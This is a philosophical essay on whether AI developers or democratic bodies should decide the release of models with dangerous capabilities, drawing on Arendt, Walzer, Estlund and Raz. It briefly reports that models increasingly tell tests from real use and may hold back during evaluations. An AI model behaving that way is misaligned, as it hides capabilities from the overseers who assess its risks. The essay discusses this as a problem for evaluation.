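# Expert Judgement and Democratic Decision on Dangerous AI Capabilities

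## Dangerous capabilities, release thresholds and the question of who decides

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic decided not to release its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the general public, largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the tests and the reasons for the decision. No public body had to approve or review the decision, and according to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator had the authority to demand it.

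Every developer of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, tests new models for dangerous abilities, interprets the results and decides whether and how to release them. Its staff know the models better than almost any outsider, but most of the people a mistake would hurt don't work there and have no say in the decision. Democracies usually treat experts as advisers whose opinions a legislature may reject. The dispute is over whether developers' judgements about danger deserve more authority than that.

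### The basic terms

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could contribute to severe harm, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. A capability counts as dangerous even if no one has yet used it to cause harm. "Severe" has no agreed meaning, but for regulatory purposes Anthropic counts harms on the scale of more than 50 deaths in a single incident or a billion dollars of damage. Many dangerous capabilities are also useful. For example, a model that finds flaws in software can help engineers repair them as well as help intruders exploit them.

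A capability evaluation tests whether a model has a given capability. Some evaluations consist of questions or tasks that a computer can score. In red teaming, specialists spend hours trying to get the model to provide dangerous help. In an uplift trial, researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Developers often run these tests on a version of the model that lacks the usual training to refuse, because a refusal would hide the capability. The tests have become less dependable. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

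A capability threshold is a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which a developer says it will add safeguards or hold a model back. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known chemical or biological weapons. Some developers also set a warning level below the threshold. Google reported in 2025 that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview had passed an "early warning" level for cyberattacks, according to *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025), which adds that the companies have largely defined these thresholds themselves. Regulators have tended to use a cruder measure, the amount of computation used in training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) gives the two best-known figures: the European Union's AI Act presumes a systemic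 risk above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, and an American executive order of 2023, since rescinded, required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. A developer can count operations before testing the model, but the count is only a rough guide to what the model can do.

A risk threshold is the highest level of expected harm that someone has declared tolerable. In principle, one can derive a capability threshold from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government will tolerate at most 10 extra deaths a year from biological attacks carried out with a model's help, that two groups attempt such an attack each year, and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. If the model raises each group's chance of success by *d*, the expected number of extra deaths is 2 × *d* × 10,000, which reaches 10 when *d* is 0.0005. The capability threshold is then the degree of help that raises the chance of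 success by 0.05 percentage points. A trial with a few dozen volunteers could not detect so small a difference, and the other inputs are guesses too. Newman and colleagues observe that industry has mostly used capability thresholds, although risk thresholds are becoming more common.

Safeguards reduce the risk from a capable model. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, running a second program that blocks dangerous exchanges, monitoring accounts, restricting who gets access, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) from theft. A developer may add safeguards without being sure they are needed. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

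### From a test score to a release

An invented model, Heron, can show how a threshold and the tests for it fit together. A year before Heron exists, its developer sets a danger threshold of significant help to a science graduate in producing a known biological weapon. When training ends, staff give a version that doesn't refuse requests an automated test of laboratory troubleshooting. Heron answers 78% of the questions correctly, compared with an average of 65% for specialists. In an uplift trial, forty biology graduates then each write a plan for growing a harmless virus, twenty with Heron and twenty with only a search engine, and graders count the mistakes that would ruin the work. The plans written with Heron average four such mistakes and the others seven, and nobody in either group writes a faultless plan. Five red-teamers then spend a week with the model. Three compare it to a competent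 colleague, and two find that its advice becomes unreliable beyond what the published literature covers.

The scores do not settle whether Heron crosses the threshold. The biosecurity team thinks it probably does not, but a reviewer from another team objects that four mistakes are few enough for a patient person to correct. The officer in charge concludes that the company cannot rule out that Heron has crossed the threshold and should proceed as if it had. Engineers add a filter for dangerous biology and tighten the security of the weights. Outside testers attack the filter for two weeks and find one way through, which the engineers close.

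Some risk remains because there may be another way past the filter. The chief executive weighs that risk against Heron's value to medical research, the revenue it would bring and a rival's launch next month. The chief executive then releases the model to the public with the filter on, and to a few vetted laboratories with it off.

Anthropic's real procedure is similar. Specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment, and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision. Release is also a less natural checkpoint than the story suggests. Company staff may use a model for weeks before the public sees it, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, warns in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that an unreleased model can still leak or be misused by insiders. She would rather assess each company's most capable models every quarter,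 because commercial pressure to launch could rush any check required before release.

### Measurement, determination and acceptability

Heron's developer made three judgements that public argument often treats as one.

The measurement is the finding about what the model did in the test, such as four serious mistakes against seven, or 78% against 65%. It can be wrong if the graders were careless or the model held back, but other people can check it by rerunning the test. In one trial with Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to construct catastrophic scenarios, and no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings. That result is a measurement, and it doesn't by itself establish how dangerous the model is.

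The determination is the conclusion, drawn from evaluations and other evidence, that a model does or does not cross a capability threshold. It requires inferring from test results how the model would perform outside the test, and also interpreting the threshold's wording, which can matter as much as any score. Anthropic's higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns significant help to more capable groups in making novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The company concedes that on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already give such groups "significant help", since they make people more productive in general. It took the threshold to mean something closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and determined that Mythos Preview fell short. Someone who preferred the literal reading could accept every measurement and still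 conclude that the model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic acknowledges that its overall finding of low catastrophic risk "involves judgment calls". The model had reached the top score on many of the objectively scored tests, so the company had to rely more on trends and its own staff's impressions. With such evidence, someone must decide how much proof to require. Declaring Heron harmless when it is dangerous could lead to deaths, while declaring it dangerous when it is harmless would keep a useful tool from medical researchers. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk, and its weight depends on the harm each error would do.

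The acceptability judgement is about whether a given risk is worth taking, for whom and for what benefit. Two people may agree on Heron's scores, and that it crosses the threshold, but still disagree about the launch because one cares more about new medicines and the other about the worst case. It is not at all clear what training would make someone an expert in that disagreement. Deciding "for whom" also includes deciding who gets access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* objects that company frameworks and government rules specify what developers must do as capability rises, but little about who may then obtain the capability. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic also decided this by choosing which partners got access.

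Determining whether a model has crossed a capability threshold need not settle whether releasing it is acceptable. Anthropic notes that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview did not stem from the requirements of its own policy, which would have allowed the release. Heron's developer released Heron to the public even while treating it as over the threshold.

The judgements are often confused, partly because the same people often make them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic policy under which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the ultimate determination and also decided on deployment. Critics confuse the judgements too. Julie Guirado of the Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, complained in Persuasion (2026) that no independent body had evaluated Mythos Preview and that Anthropic had decided alone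 what to do about it. She appears to be mistaken about the evaluation, since Anthropic lists government organisations among the outside groups that tested the model. But her complaint about the decision is valid, because outsiders took part only in the measurement, while the company made the determination and the acceptability judgement itself.

### Believing an expert and obeying a decision

Deference means accepting another person's judgement because of who made it, without assessing the reasons oneself. Most people defer to a pathologist about a biopsy. The pathologist's report gives the patient good reason to believe that the tumour is malignant, but it does not oblige the patient to have an operation.

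Authority is a right to make decisions that others have a duty to respect, and it can exist without deference. A driver may think a speed limit foolish and still accept that the council was entitled to set it. Legitimacy is what makes a decision-maker's or procedure's exercise of power justified to those subject to it. Some philosophers have argued for epistocracy, a system in which people who know more either rule or have more political power than others.

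A person could believe everything Heron's developer says about the model and still deny that the developer had any right to launch it. A good record of spotting danger is a reason to believe the developer, but it doesn't establish a right to decide without a further argument. Likewise, a parliament with every right to approve Heron could be wrong about whether it is safe.

A developer deciding whether to release an AI system exercises power over the public, though not by giving orders as authorities usually do. Its decision exposes people to a risk or shields them from one, whether they agree or not, so the demand for legitimacy applies to it. Newman and colleagues make this demand when they write that private companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'". They point to food and medicines, where the law does not let manufacturers be the sole judges of their products'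 safety.

### Forms of democratic decision

A group deliberates when its members exchange reasons and information before deciding, as in a legislature or a citizens' assembly. Some democratic decisions involve little deliberation, and proposals to put AI "under democratic control" can mean quite different things.

Through legislation, elected representatives debate and pass general rules. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California has had a comparable law since January 2026. According to Just Security, neither law lets regulators halt a release. The lawyer Jonathan Tam notes in *United States*, a survey of the rules for frontier developers, that bills in Congress that would require evaluation before deployment have not yet become law.

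An agency applies such a law case by case. In New York, a new office called DIGIT will oversee the large developers, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a university centre will help it review their safety frameworks. An agency's staff are unelected and get their power from the statute. They may know as much about biology or software as the people they supervise, so choosing between a company and an agency may well mean choosing between two groups of experts.

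An elected executive can act faster and with less discussion. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, printed in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs officials to build a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities. It has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models", invites developers to submit them voluntarily for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that it does not create a compulsory licence. Later that month the administration went further and told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two newer models. The company shut them off for every customer, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported. The voluntary framework was still unpublished in mid-October,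 when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered. Voters can remove a president whose choices they dislike, but they can hardly judge the reasons for a threshold they are not allowed to read.

A referendum puts a question to the whole electorate, usually one with a yes or no answer. In 1978, Austrians voted narrowly against starting up a nuclear power station that was already complete. A referendum gives every citizen an equal say. It is better suited to a lasting question, such as whether to permit a kind of technology at all, than to repeated decisions about successive models.

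A citizens' assembly brings together a few dozen to a few hundred people, chosen by lot to resemble the population. Over several days or weekends, they hear from experts, question them, and agree on recommendations. An assembly allows more deliberation than a referendum but usually has less power, because most assemblies only advise a government or parliament. Although an assembly could hardly repeat Heron's uplift trial, it could recommend how much risk the public should bear for faster medical research.

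### What different kinds of evidence can settle

Philosophical argument can establish what would justify deference to developers and whether expertise could ever confer a right to decide, but not whether any actual company meets the conditions. Company policies and statutes show who formally holds the power. The reliability of the people judging danger has to be assessed from their track record, which is hard to interpret because a forecast of danger that leads to good safeguards may later look like a false alarm. Surveys and experiments can measure what members of the public want and how well they judge once they have time and information, but a majority's wish to be consulted does not prove that consultation would produce better decisions. Case histories show how conflicts between developers, officials and critics went. They are weakest on the most important comparison, because nobody can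 observe how a different decision-maker would have handled the same model.

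## The argument that expert truth becomes opinion in a democracy

Plato compared most people to prisoners in a cave who take shadows on the wall for real things. A philosopher who gets out and sees the world by daylight knows something the others don't, and Plato concluded that such people ought to rule. Hannah Arendt, in *Truth and Politics* (1967), and Michael Walzer, in *Philosophy and Democracy* (1981), rejected that conclusion but agreed with Plato that truth fits badly into democratic politics. When someone brings a truth to a gathering of equals, it has to compete with everyone else's opinions. The same may happen to a biosecurity team that tells a legislature a model is dangerous.

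### Arendt on truth and opinion

Arendt wrote her essay after the quarrel over her book on the trial of the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann, in which, she said, critics had lied about the facts she reported. She distinguishes rational truths from factual ones. Rational truths, such as those of mathematics, science and philosophy, come from reasoning. Factual truths concern events, and people know them through witnesses and records. One of her examples is Trotsky's part in the Russian Revolution, which Soviet history books left out. She thought facts far more fragile than theories. If someone burned every geometry book, mathematicians might in time work out the theorems again, but nobody could deduce that Trotsky had existed. She also saw lying as the typical threat to facts, whereas people usually get rational truths wrong by mistake.

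Once people accept a truth of either kind, they cannot bargain over it, and it makes no difference how many others believe it. This is why she says that truth has a "despotic character" from the standpoint of politics. Members of a legislature can compromise on a tax rate, but not on whether Germany invaded Belgium in 1914.

A person forms an opinion, in Arendt's sense, by imagining how a question looks from the positions of other people, including people who are absent. The more positions they consider, the better the opinion. Someone forming an opinion on the release of Heron, the invented model of the previous section, would think about the patient waiting for a new drug and the resident of a city that an attacker might target. Such considerations can persuade others but can't compel them to agree.

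Hannah Arendt writes that a philosopher's truth "changes its nature and becomes opinion" when it enters the market place. The philosopher arrived at it alone, by reasoning that satisfied one mind. In public it can prevail only if many people agree with it, and they may agree on something else tomorrow, so even success is a Pyrrhic victory. Socrates, for example, held that it is better to suffer wrong than to do it, but in Plato's dialogues he never manages to prove this to anyone who doubts it. Arendt sees the same need for agreement in the American Declaration of Independence, where Jefferson wrote "We hold these truths to be self-evident". By writing "we hold", he conceded that human equality needed people's agreement, though she didn't think less of equality for that.

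Arendt accepted that philosophical truth becomes one opinion among others, but she feared the same happening to facts. It is therefore misleading to summarize her view as a claim about truth in general. She thought it dangerous that people in free countries had begun to treat Germany's support for Hitler as a matter of opinion. "Freedom of opinion is a farce unless factual information is guaranteed," she wrote. When witnesses disagree, people usually go with the majority, which she called "a wholly unsatisfactory procedure" because most of the witnesses may be lying.

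Since citizens cannot produce facts by voting, she valued institutions that the state protects but that stay out of the struggle for power, above all courts and universities. Judges have issued rulings and scholars have published truths that were very unwelcome. She thought constitutional governments had an interest in leaving such people outside their control. In return, truth-tellers have to leave political decisions to others. Scientists who champion some interest give up the impartiality that made them credible. She was especially suspicious of professional truth-tellers who discover "some happy coincidence between truth and interest".

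A developer's evaluation staff would fail this test, because their employer profits from a release and both reports the finding and acts on it. A finding of danger is somewhat more credible because it goes against the company's interest in selling the model, although a reputation for building powerful models also has commercial value.

### Walzer on the right to decide

Walzer is willing to suppose that philosophers can discover objectively right answers about justice, but he asks what standing those answers have among citizens who have not accepted them. Following Rousseau, he argues that the people's claim to rule rests on their having to obey the laws, not on what they know. They can obey as free men and women only if they also make the laws, so they have "a right to act wrongly".

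The right has limits. The people may not single out particular persons or groups for worse treatment, and they may not take away anyone's future right to take part. They may also decide only about what is theirs, so citizens can redistribute their own income but not a neighbouring country's.

Walzer defends this view against the philosopher Richard Wollheim's puzzle. A citizen concludes that policy A ought to be carried out, and the majority then chooses policy B. As a democrat, the citizen now seems to believe that both A and B ought to be carried out, which is incoherent. Walzer replies that the citizen should have concluded only that the people ought to choose A. He imagines having two buttons on his desk, one for each policy. His belief that A is right gives him a reason to argue for A in the assembly, but it does not entitle him to press the button for A.

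Walzer worries mainly about courts. Suppose philosophers prove that everyone has a right to welfare, and judges begin to enforce it. Case by case, the judges would decide how generous welfare should be and, indirectly, how high taxes must go. Even if the philosophers were right, citizens would lose control over the questions that democratic revolutions had been fought over. Walzer therefore separates validation, in which a philosopher shows that a principle is correct, from authorisation, in which citizens give it force among themselves. In a democracy, he writes, "truth is indeed another opinion", so the philosopher may campaign for a principle like anybody else but must accept the risk of losing.

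*Beyond Personhood* (2024), a paper on accountability for AI, makes a similar point when discussing how to align AI with human values. It says that a democratic decision is legitimate because of the procedure that produced it, whether or not the decision is correct. But Walzer's limits matter a great deal when the decision is about a dangerous model. A pathogen made with Heron's help would spread to other countries. A parliament that accepted that risk would be accepting it for foreigners who had no vote, and Walzer's argument doesn't give a people the right to make mistakes that harm their neighbours.

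### The argument in steps

Applied to a developer's determination that a model does or does not cross a capability threshold, the reasoning of the two essays comes to this:

1. A determination is true or false, whoever assents to it.
2. A democratic procedure gives each participant's assent equal weight.
3. So, within the procedure, the determination has only the weight of the assent it wins.
4. To give a claim only that weight is to treat it as an opinion.
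5. So a democratic procedure treats the determination as an opinion.

This is a reconstruction, since neither author wrote about AI and no one appears to have applied either essay to developers' determinations. The nearest attempt is *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026), which draws on Arendt. It compares the AI scientist Yann LeCun, who insists that ChatGPT only appears intelligent, to Plato's enlightened expert who sees past the shadows. That comparison concerns who gets to say what AI really is and does not address who may release it.

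Plato concluded that if democracy treats truths as opinions, it should not decide questions that have true answers. Modern technocrats, who would hand government to experts, reason in much the same way. Arendt rejects this conclusion because she thinks a government of truth-tellers would be as tyrannical as any other despotism. She wants independent institutions to supply the facts and leave the governing to others. Walzer rejects it because he thinks outsiders owe respect to the decisions citizens make for themselves.

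The earlier steps are weaker than they look. Step 3 holds for the final count but not for the discussion before it. A toxicologist and a florist have one vote each, but the toxicologist may change forty other people's minds. A legislature can also give a determination more weight than its members' assent would give it. Suppose it passes a law barring the release of any model that a public agency finds to be over a threshold. The agency's finding on Heron would then bind everyone, even if most legislators privately disagreed with it, because they had assented to the procedure in advance. Walzer allows such arrangements if the people adopt them and can repeal them, though he thinks it unwise to give away very much power. Whether a democracy treats determinations as opinions therefore depends partly on what its citizens have voted for.

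### What a vote changes

Step 4 conflates three questions that can have different answers: whether a claim is true, whether people have good reason to believe it, and whether a decision based on it binds them. Suppose a parliament votes 300 to 200 that Heron does not cross its threshold. If Heron could give a science graduate significant help in producing a known biological weapon before the vote, it still can afterwards.

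The vote also doesn't usually give anyone much reason to believe the claim, although in principle it could. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved that if voters judge independently, and each is right more often than not, the majority is more likely to be right than a single voter. According to David Estlund's *Making truth safe for democracy* (1993), if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 1,000 is right about 74% of the time, and in a group of 10,000 about 98%. Below 50% the effect reverses, so at 49% the majority in a group of 10,000 would be right only about 2% of the time. Estlund objects that nobody can publicly establish whether the voters are above or below 50% without already knowing the right answers. Heron raises a second difficulty, since members of parliament who had all read the same summary from the developer would not be judging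 independently.

A vote does affect whether a determination is binding. If the parliament has the authority to decide on the release, its decision stands even if it misjudged the model. So the reconstructed argument is correct about binding force, but it gives no reason to think that a determination is merely an opinion in any other respect. Plato's further step also needs the premise that whoever is most likely to be right ought to decide, which the five steps don't supply.

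### Fact, theory or forecast

How much of Arendt's account applies to AI depends on what kind of truth a determination is, and different parts of a determination are different kinds of truth.

The measurements behind it are factual truths in her sense. Graders counted the serious mistakes in Heron's uplift trial, and other people know the totals from the graders' testimony and the company's files. It would be absurd for a legislature to vote on those numbers. The danger is that someone falsifies or withholds them, and the remedy is to guarantee the information, for example by giving outside testers access and requiring the developer to keep its logs. In one respect the measurements are safer than her historical facts, such as the events of August 1914, because another team can repeat an uplift trial. But that team needs the same version of the model, and the company controls who gets it.

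A determination also relies on general claims, such as the claim that novices fail mainly because they lack practical skills that no written advice can supply. She would classify this claim, like the rest of science, as a rational truth. Its opposite is error, which other researchers can expose by experiment. It doesn't seem to change in the market place the way she describes, because her passage is about philosophical truths, which a thinker reaches alone and can hardly demonstrate to anyone else. Legislators who cannot follow the biology can still see whether the biologists agree. When the biologists are divided, legislators have to choose between them largely on trust, and the claim then does begin to function like an opinion.

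Experts also make forecasts, such as the prediction that someone will get past Heron's filter and make a weapon within two years. Arendt says that all factual truth concerns the past, while the future is open to human action. Jean-Claude Monod applies this to policy in Eurozine's *Between post-truth and epistemocracy* (2017). He points out that nobody could prove in advance whether a universal basic income would do good or harm, so citizens had to debate it based on probabilities and their values. A forecast about Heron cannot settle a debate the way an established fact can. It is still more than a guess, because people can later compare it with what happened, and a forecaster with a good record deserves more belief than one with a bad record.

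The determination that Heron can give a graduate significant help describes the model as it is now, even though it concerns what would happen if a graduate sought its help. Calling a glass brittle likewise describes the glass before anyone drops it. Someone has to choose what "significant" means, as Anthropic did when it interpreted its own threshold for Mythos Preview, and there is no prior truth for that choice to match. Once the choice is made, the determination is true or false today, and it most resembles a scientific inference from limited tests. It becomes a forecast when the threshold refers to the harm that would follow a release, because that harm also depends on what attackers do and how well the safeguards work.

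Forecasts can be mistaken for measurements when they include numbers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) argues that arguments about AI's long-term dangers imitate mathematical rigour, hide how little anyone knows about the future, and look neutral while drawing attention away from democratic questions. This criticism is about speculation on human extinction, so it hardly applies to a count of mistakes in an uplift trial. It applies more to a threshold derived from expected deaths, such as the previous section's invented 0.05 percentage points, which looked precise but was based on guesses.

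### Who can recognise an expert

Some democrats have resisted Plato by denying that political questions have true answers. Estlund thinks this is unnecessary. He says the case for rule by the wise rests on three claims: that statements about what a society ought to do can be true or false, that a few people know these truths much better than others, and that their knowledge is a strong moral reason for giving them power. He is willing to grant the first two for the sake of argument, and notes that denying them involves philosophical positions most people find strange. He also does not think democrats can rest their case on how political participation improves citizens' characters, because the good done by a system that prevented many atrocities could outweigh that benefit.

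Estlund attacks a fourth claim, that enough of the people who lack the knowledge can identify those who have it. The other claims can't be put into practice without it. A car owner can find a good mechanic without understanding engines, by checking whether the car runs well afterwards. Politics has no such test, because people disagree about what counts as success. Estlund argues that even if some people can recognise wisdom, reasonable people could doubt any particular candidate, and they are entitled to a justification they can accept before the candidate gets power over them. So someone can hold that there are political truths, and even that some people know them, without accepting that those people should rule.

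This argument works well against a developer who claims to know whether Heron's benefits are worth its risks, because people disagree about what would count as getting that right. It is less decisive about determinations of dangerous capabilities, where the developer is more like the mechanic, since its staff either noticed a capability or missed it. But if good safeguards follow a warning, there may be nothing to check the warning against.

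Estlund also describes a case in which it would be unreasonable to reject someone's word. An observer may reasonably think that a man looks ill, but should normally drop that belief once the man says he feels fine. Developers have something like this inside knowledge of their models. But outsiders have more reason to doubt developers than the observer has to doubt the man, because a company can gain a great deal from a favourable report and can misread its own tests.

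Christopher Jay (2009), in *Keeping Truth Safe From Democracy*, argues that the difficulty of recognising experts is as much a problem for democrats as for defenders of expert rule, because voters who cannot tell who is competent will also elect the wrong people. He adds that some political truths are ordinary, such as whether raising interest rates affects inflation, and that there is no special mystery about who could investigate them. Even if an election does not require everyone to believe that the winner is wise, the losing voters still have to live under a government they may reasonably think incompetent. Estlund therefore needs something other than the difficulty of recognising experts to explain why an equal vote is easier for them to accept than rule by an expert.

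### Agreed facts and the risk of demagogy

A more radical response to Plato is to keep claims to truth out of democratic politics altogether. Carlo Invernizzi-Accetti defends this position in *Beyond Populism and Technocracy* (Moore, Invernizzi-Accetti et al., 2020), an exchange among five scholars. He argues that people who think politics is about carrying out some truth must regard their opponents as simply in error, and that they have no reason to tolerate error. In his view, democracy works because rival groups set such claims aside and take turns in power.

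The historian Sophia Rosenfeld answers in the same exchange that people who cannot agree that the planet is warming have no way to begin a debate on climate policy. She seems to be right, at least about facts. Members of a parliament who could not agree on what happened in Heron's trial would have no basis for arguing about its release. Invernizzi-Accetti's warning is more convincing when the dispute is about how much risk is worth taking, because a claim to possess the truth could then shut people out.

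Agreeing on facts is harder when most of the people who can establish them work for one side. Alfred Moore, another contributor, observes that a claim becomes politically valuable once people regard it as beyond dispute, which gives everyone a motive to fight over which claims get that status. He would have experts show their disagreements, for instance by voting. Votes by expert committees evaluating medicines in the United States revealed that different disciplines judged risk differently. For Heron, this would mean telling legislators that the company could not rule out danger and also that one reviewer disagreed with the biosecurity team.

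Zeynep Pamuk goes further, proposing that rival experts cross-examine one another before a jury of citizens, who would decide which claims a policy should rest on. Experiments can test how well citizens handle such evidence. Her proposal also depends on finding rival experts, and she warns that research funders greatly influence which views anyone develops. Rival experts on AI could be very scarce, because an outside expert needs access to the model as well as money.

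Monod argues in Eurozine that completely separating truth from politics would leave democracy open to demagogues. His example is President Trump's claim to have seen a million and a half people at his inauguration in 2017, when photographs showed a much smaller crowd than Barack Obama's. A minister eager for Heron's launch could dismiss an alarming trial as "the company's opinion" with the same disregard for facts. The reconstructed argument would not support the minister, because its first step is that the determination is true or false whatever anyone thinks of it.

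He also sees a danger in the opposite habit. During the euro crisis, defenders of austerity described it as an objective necessity and dismissed their critics as irrational, and populist movements responded by rejecting everything the established media reported. A developer that presented a launch as dictated by its test results would invite a similar reaction.

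## Whether expertise gives a right to decide

Suppose Heron's developer does understand the model better than anyone else. Some philosophers think such knowledge could give the company authority, because people ought to follow whoever helps them act well. Others think knowledge gives nobody authority over other people without something else, such as consent or a fair procedure. Walzer took the second view, but the first goes beyond Plato's claim that the wise should rule.

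### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked how anyone could have a duty to set aside their own judgement and follow someone else's. His answer, the service conception of authority, is that authorities earn obedience by helping the people who obey them. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* (Hershovitz, 2003) quotes the main condition, which Raz called the normal justification thesis. Under this thesis, A normally has authority over B if B is likely to act better on the reasons B already has by treating A's directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

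Hershovitz gives the example of Andy, who is ill and knows nothing about medicine. Andy will probably take a better medicine by obeying a doctor, Eboo, than by choosing for himself, so Eboo has authority over him in that matter. Dave is also ill, but he is a doctor, so his mother has no authority over him when she recommends folk remedies. Eboo might have authority even over Dave, who knows slightly more about the illness, if worry impairs Dave's judgement of his own case. Authority of this kind varies from person to person, and it doesn't always rest on knowledge. A government can have authority over which side of the road people drive on simply because everybody needs to drive on the same one.

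Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, explains two further conditions. Getting the question right must matter more than people deciding it for themselves, which may be true of medicine but is hardly true of marriage. People must also be able to form a trustworthy belief that the authority meets these conditions, because otherwise their obedience would be haphazard. When all the conditions are met, an order replaces the reasons the authority has already weighed. Raz compares the order to a court's judgment, after which the parties cannot argue the same case again.

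Suppose a health ministry must decide whether hospital laboratories may use Heron with its biology filter off. The ministry wants to help patients and prevent an attack, but it employs nobody who can test the model. If the developer tells it to keep the filter on everywhere except in three laboratories, the ministry will probably serve both aims better by obeying than by guessing. Under Raz's theory, the developer would then have some authority over the ministry.

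The theory gives the developer much less authority over the public. The company gives no orders to residents of a city that an attacker might target, so they have nothing to obey. One could stretch the theory to ask whether residents would do better to leave the release to the developer than to judge Heron individually or through a parliament or agency. But a parliament or agency that heard the developer's findings might decide as well as the company would, without giving up its own judgement.

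Hershovitz objects that Raz's thesis tests only the content of orders. People don't mind whether a doctor finds the right treatment by reading the literature or by asking a colleague, but they do mind when a government makes even a good decision in secret, because they can't follow the debate or influence it. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz later considered whether political authority also needs a special bond between rulers and ruled, formed by consent or by membership of a community. Whether or not governments need such a bond, an AI company has none with most of the people its model could harm.

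### Incompetent voters and early warnings

The political philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy by arguing that ignorant voters harm others, without claiming that experts have earned the right to rule. In a 2011 article he compares an electorate to a jury. A defendant could fairly complain if the jurors had ignored the evidence or convicted him out of spite, and citizens could make the same complaint about voters who chose a government that way. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan on Bet On It, quotes Brennan's reply to the charge that he confuses expertise with authority. Brennan says he would be confusing the two if he treated expertise as enough to justify someone's power over other people, but he claims only that incompetence is a reason for someone not to have such power.

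By that standard, a parliament that voted on Heron without reading the trial results would act unjustly, and so would a chief executive who overruled the biosecurity team to meet a launch date. Brennan's principle disqualifies careless decision-makers of every kind, but it gives nobody the right to decide. One arrangement he discusses in *Against Democracy* (2016) is a council of citizens who have passed a demanding test and can veto laws but not make them. A similar council could block the release of a model. The developer's staff might well pass the test, but their employer's stake in the launch would give them a conflict of interest.

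A more practical argument for letting developers decide is about timing. New abilities can appear suddenly when a company trains a larger model, and its staff may discover them weeks or months before any outsider could. By the time a legislature had heard evidence, someone might have stolen the model. In *Final Authority in AI Governance*, Wang (2026) uses the term "frontier-provider sovereignty" for the view that developers should have unusually strong control over release because they are likely "to know the danger first". Wang finds the clearest statement of this view in a June 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which calls for technical testing and for blocking or reversing the release of models that fall short. But a government could enforce such a rule as well as a company could, so the proposal, as Wang describes it, doesn't require developers to make the final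 decision.

Knowing about a danger first is a much better reason to let someone stop an activity than to let them proceed with it. Whoever first smells gas in a building may tell everyone to get out, but that doesn't give them the right to decide when people can go back in. Similarly, Heron's developer could freeze the model as soon as a test looked alarming, but having seen the danger first wouldn't entitle it to launch the model later. The developer also learns of dangerous abilities before outsiders partly because it controls access to the model. Outsiders would learn of them sooner if an agency's staff took part in the tests.

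Wang's own objection is that developers would have "authority without consequence". A developer may judge a model's dangers well in general but know little about a particular hospital's patients, contracts or legal duties. Wang would therefore let developers limit what dangerous models can do, but give the final say over each use to the organisation that carries it out and answers for the results. Wang is promoting a control system built on this idea. The idea suits ordinary business decisions better than catastrophic ones, because a hospital whose carelessness with Heron started an epidemic could not answer for the results either.

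### Being right and being the boss

Estlund (2007) argues in *Democratic Authority* that even real expertise does not give the expert a right to decide. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Doctors know more than their patients, he points out, but their right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Heron's users arguably consent to some risks when they accept the terms of service, but the victims of an attack would not have consented to any.

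Estlund used the point in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006) to argue against giving economists more votes than other people. Caplan replied that majorities boss people just as much as a panel of economists would. Estlund agreed in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006), and added that "What makes you boss?" is a real question that some bosses can answer satisfactorily.

Estlund argues that democracy's authority depends on more than fairness. Tossing a coin between two policies would also give everyone equal influence, but hardly anyone would feel bound by the result. He compares democracy to a jury trial. If a jury acquits a guilty man, his neighbours still have a duty not to punish him themselves. The verdict binds them because trials, with their testimony and cross-examination, tend to reach the right answer. A democratic law can bind in the same way if the procedure that produced it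 does better than chance and people have no reasonable ground for rejecting that procedure. Estlund concedes that a more accurate procedure might exist, but its accuracy would not give it authority if reasonable people could reject it.

For Heron, this suggests a public board that hears the developer's evidence, lets rival experts question it, and then rules. The ruling would bind the company even if it were mistaken. The developer's internal review has some of the same virtues, since a colleague objected and an officer weighed the objection, but the public has no comparable reason to accept the review's results as binding.

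Critics find it hard to say which points of view count as reasonable. Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, tries to avoid distinguishing reasonable views from unreasonable ones and starts instead from Raz's account of authority. An expert's orders are useful because they make up for other people's less reliable judgement. They stop being useful if people find deciding whom to obey as hard as answering the original question. Viehoff thinks that in a society with many outlooks, citizens either have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different experts, so no single expert has authority over everybody.

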